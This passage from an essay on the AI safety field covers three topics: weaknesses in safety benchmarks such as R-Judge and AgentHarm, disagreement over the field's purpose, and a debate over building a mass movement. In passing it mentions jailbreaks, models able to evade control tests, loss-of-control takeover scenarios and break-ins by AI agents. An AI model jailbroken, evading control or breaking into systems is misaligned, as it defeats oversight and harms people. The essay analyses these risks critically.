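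Later studies mostly support the general warning. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 10 per cent between safety and general ability. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that tests of what a model tends to do correlate less with ability than tests of what it knows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual failings.

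Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings would be right. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

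The scoring method also affected how strongly R-Judge scores correlated with a standard knowledge test. The correlation was 71 per cent when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16 per cent when they counted only how often a model recognised safe records. Ren and colleagues had found a similar contrast between two ways of scoring how well models judge their own uncertainty.

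The studies disagree most clearly about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models resisted them less well. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation in 21 models, but when they expanded the group to 41, more capable models resisted better, with a correlation of 34 per cent. They used different jailbreaks as well as newer models, and the change between their two groups could be chance, so the earlier result may have been right at the time. But it can't be treated as a fact about current models. None of these studies repeats the whole 2024 analysis on the models of late 2026.

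A benchmark that doesn't track ability may still be a poor guide to safety. In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, scored best of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. The same model recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to re-examine a set of benchmarks that seemed to escape safetywashing. It found that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them hardly correlated with one another either. Safety may therefore not be a single quantity that a field can increase.

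### Whose purpose counts?

All four standards need a baseline. Merton and Selznick compare an organisation with its purpose, Gamson compares gains with demands, and someone has to decide which predictions and scores matter. But people in AI safety don't agree on the field's purpose. Of the 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, or about people gradually losing influence over their institutions. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and some said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause.

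The real disagreement is probably wider, because everyone McLean interviewed took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations.

Going back to the founders' purpose doesn't solve the problem, as MIRI's history shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years he had decided that such a system could be disastrous, and the institute turned to making it safe. By the standard of its founding purpose, the institute went badly wrong, but hardly anyone who worries about AI would judge it that way, because Yudkowsky changed the purpose after concluding that it was dangerous. However, people who drop a purpose because it is inconvenient can also say that they have learned something. We can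 ask what evidence they had, and whether they would have accepted it if the change had meant losing money or influence.

A baseline is also the product of earlier translation, so replacing it with an older document would only take us back to an earlier bargain. When the British government wrote in 2023 that its new institute would test for both bias and loss of control, it was already trying to satisfy people with different worries. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy after it had decided to build advanced models itself.

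Since no baseline is neutral, we should judge a change against several of them and report where the verdicts agree. If the change would be worse for both people who fear losing control of AI and people who mainly fear discrimination, we can criticise it without settling their disagreement. If the verdicts differ, we can still say the change was worse for one purpose and better for another.

An analyst could cheat by choosing baselines that are nearly the same. To make this harder, the list should include a purpose held by people who opposed the change and one held by people who have to live with its results. The analyst also shouldn't count baselines like votes, because two purposes on one side don't outweigh a third if the third is preventing a disaster.

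### From description to verdict

Actor-network theory can supply the first part of an assessment, and the other standards can supply much of the rest. The work would go in this order:

1. Describe the change neutrally, by Callon's rules. We should also look for people whom the documents leave out, for allies who have gained a share in decisions, and for means that people have begun to defend for their own sake.
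2. Fix the description. We write it down and show it to supporters and critics before anyone judges the change. Otherwise we may drop awkward details once we know which verdict we prefer. We can correct mistakes later, as long as we do so openly.
3. State the baselines, and say who holds each one.
4. Test the technical claims with competent people, at least some of whom don't depend on the allies in question. At this point the analyst has to give up agnosticism.
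5. Compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. If a fish stock falls by a tenth after a new programme begins, the programme may look like a failure, but it was a success if the stock would otherwise have halved.

The table applies this to the two cases, using only what the public documents support. "Probably" marks a judgement that missing facts could overturn.

| | The UK institute's new name | Anthropic's dropped pause pledge |
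|---|---|---|
| Who gained a share in decisions? | The Home Office, through a joint team | Nobody gained a seat, but rivals' progress now affects whether Anthropic pauses |
| Has a means become an end? | Unknown; keeping the companies' goodwill could become one | Unknown; staying ahead of rivals could become one |
| What did acceptance bring? | The prime minister's attention; effect on the companies unknown | Rivals copied the original policy, but no American law made them pause |
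| Does the changed programme solve new problems? | Yes, in testing hacking skills; unknown for loss of control | Unknown; the new Risk Reports would have to reveal dangers that the old thresholds missed |
| Which technical claim needs testing? | That the tests would catch a model able to evade control: unknown | That models trained since the change have adequate safeguards: unknown |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Unknown; much of the same testing might have continued | Unknown; rivals might have carried on regardless |
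| Verdict if the aim is to prevent loss of control | Probably better | Unknown |
| Verdict if the aim is to reduce all serious harms from AI | Probably worse on bias; overall unknown | Unknown |
| Verdict if the aim is to make AI companies answer to outsiders | Unknown | Probably worse |

Neither change gets the same verdict under all three baselines. The verdict of "probably better" for the institute rests on the hacking test that reached the prime minister, and it would weaken if the institute would have run that test under its old name. The verdict of "probably worse" for Anthropic rests on the loss of a promise with a fixed trigger. Outsiders now have more reports to read but can no longer point to a threshold and say that the company must stop. A finding of corruption would also require evidence that Anthropic made the change to suit allies such as investors.

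### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

We can also use the procedure before making a change. Some people in AI safety want to build a popular movement because they think quiet work with officials and companies has failed. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues against it. Leicht wrote it two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues for a broader base that includes "normies", or people outside the field.

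Leicht expects such a movement to drift. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI won't draw large crowds, so organisers would have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general. They would also need simple demands, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. He points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand by now. Supporters often see a change of demand as betrayal. This is Merton's displacement of goals, with a slogan rather than an office rule becoming an end in itself. Leicht also fears something close to Selznick's co-optation, in which the more popular causes take over the movement.

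Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 American senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition mattered because it looked genuine. If safety funders start organising protests, opponents can dismiss all public concern as bought. And if protesters behave badly, people may blame the field's experts.

Transformer answers that the quiet strategy has left a gap for industry lobbyists and populists. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape it. On this view, worries about jobs and surveillance could lead people to worry about existential risk, since both kinds of worry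 involve losing power to machines and the companies that own them.

In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might expect. That is plausible, but we can't predict from one comparison how people will react to a message that everyone may die.

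Both sides accept that warning about extinction alone won't attract a crowd and that a broad coalition would change the message, but they disagree about whether the original concern would survive. Gamson's finding about single demands gives Leicht some support, though it comes from groups active before 1945 and Goldstone's reanalysis weakens it.

Leicht and McCoy also compare the movement with different alternatives. Leicht compares it with the public support that already exists, which he thinks organisers could spoil. McCoy compares it with a populist campaign that goes ahead without anyone from AI safety. If such a campaign is coming anyway, McCoy's comparison is more relevant, because staying out won't keep the debate simple or expert.

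A broad coalition looks promising if the aim is to reduce all serious harms from AI or to make companies answer to outsiders, because it would bring in people who already bear some of the harm. Whether it would help prevent loss of control is unknown. Leicht says that a movement with this aim has no visible measure of success comparable to the deaths that road safety campaigners can count. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have given campaigners something to count, although a year without break-ins wouldn't prove that the danger had passed.

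One option does reasonably well on all three baselines. People in AI safety could join existing campaigns, say openly who is paying, and support demands that serve both sides, such as independent testing of advanced models before release. Leicht recommends narrow groups with their own causes, and McCoy wants alliances. Before joining, people in AI safety should write down which demands concern loss of control and set a date, perhaps two years ahead, to check how many remain in the coalition's platform and how many have become law. If the coalition is winning but has dropped those demands, Leicht was right about the drift, and they should leave.
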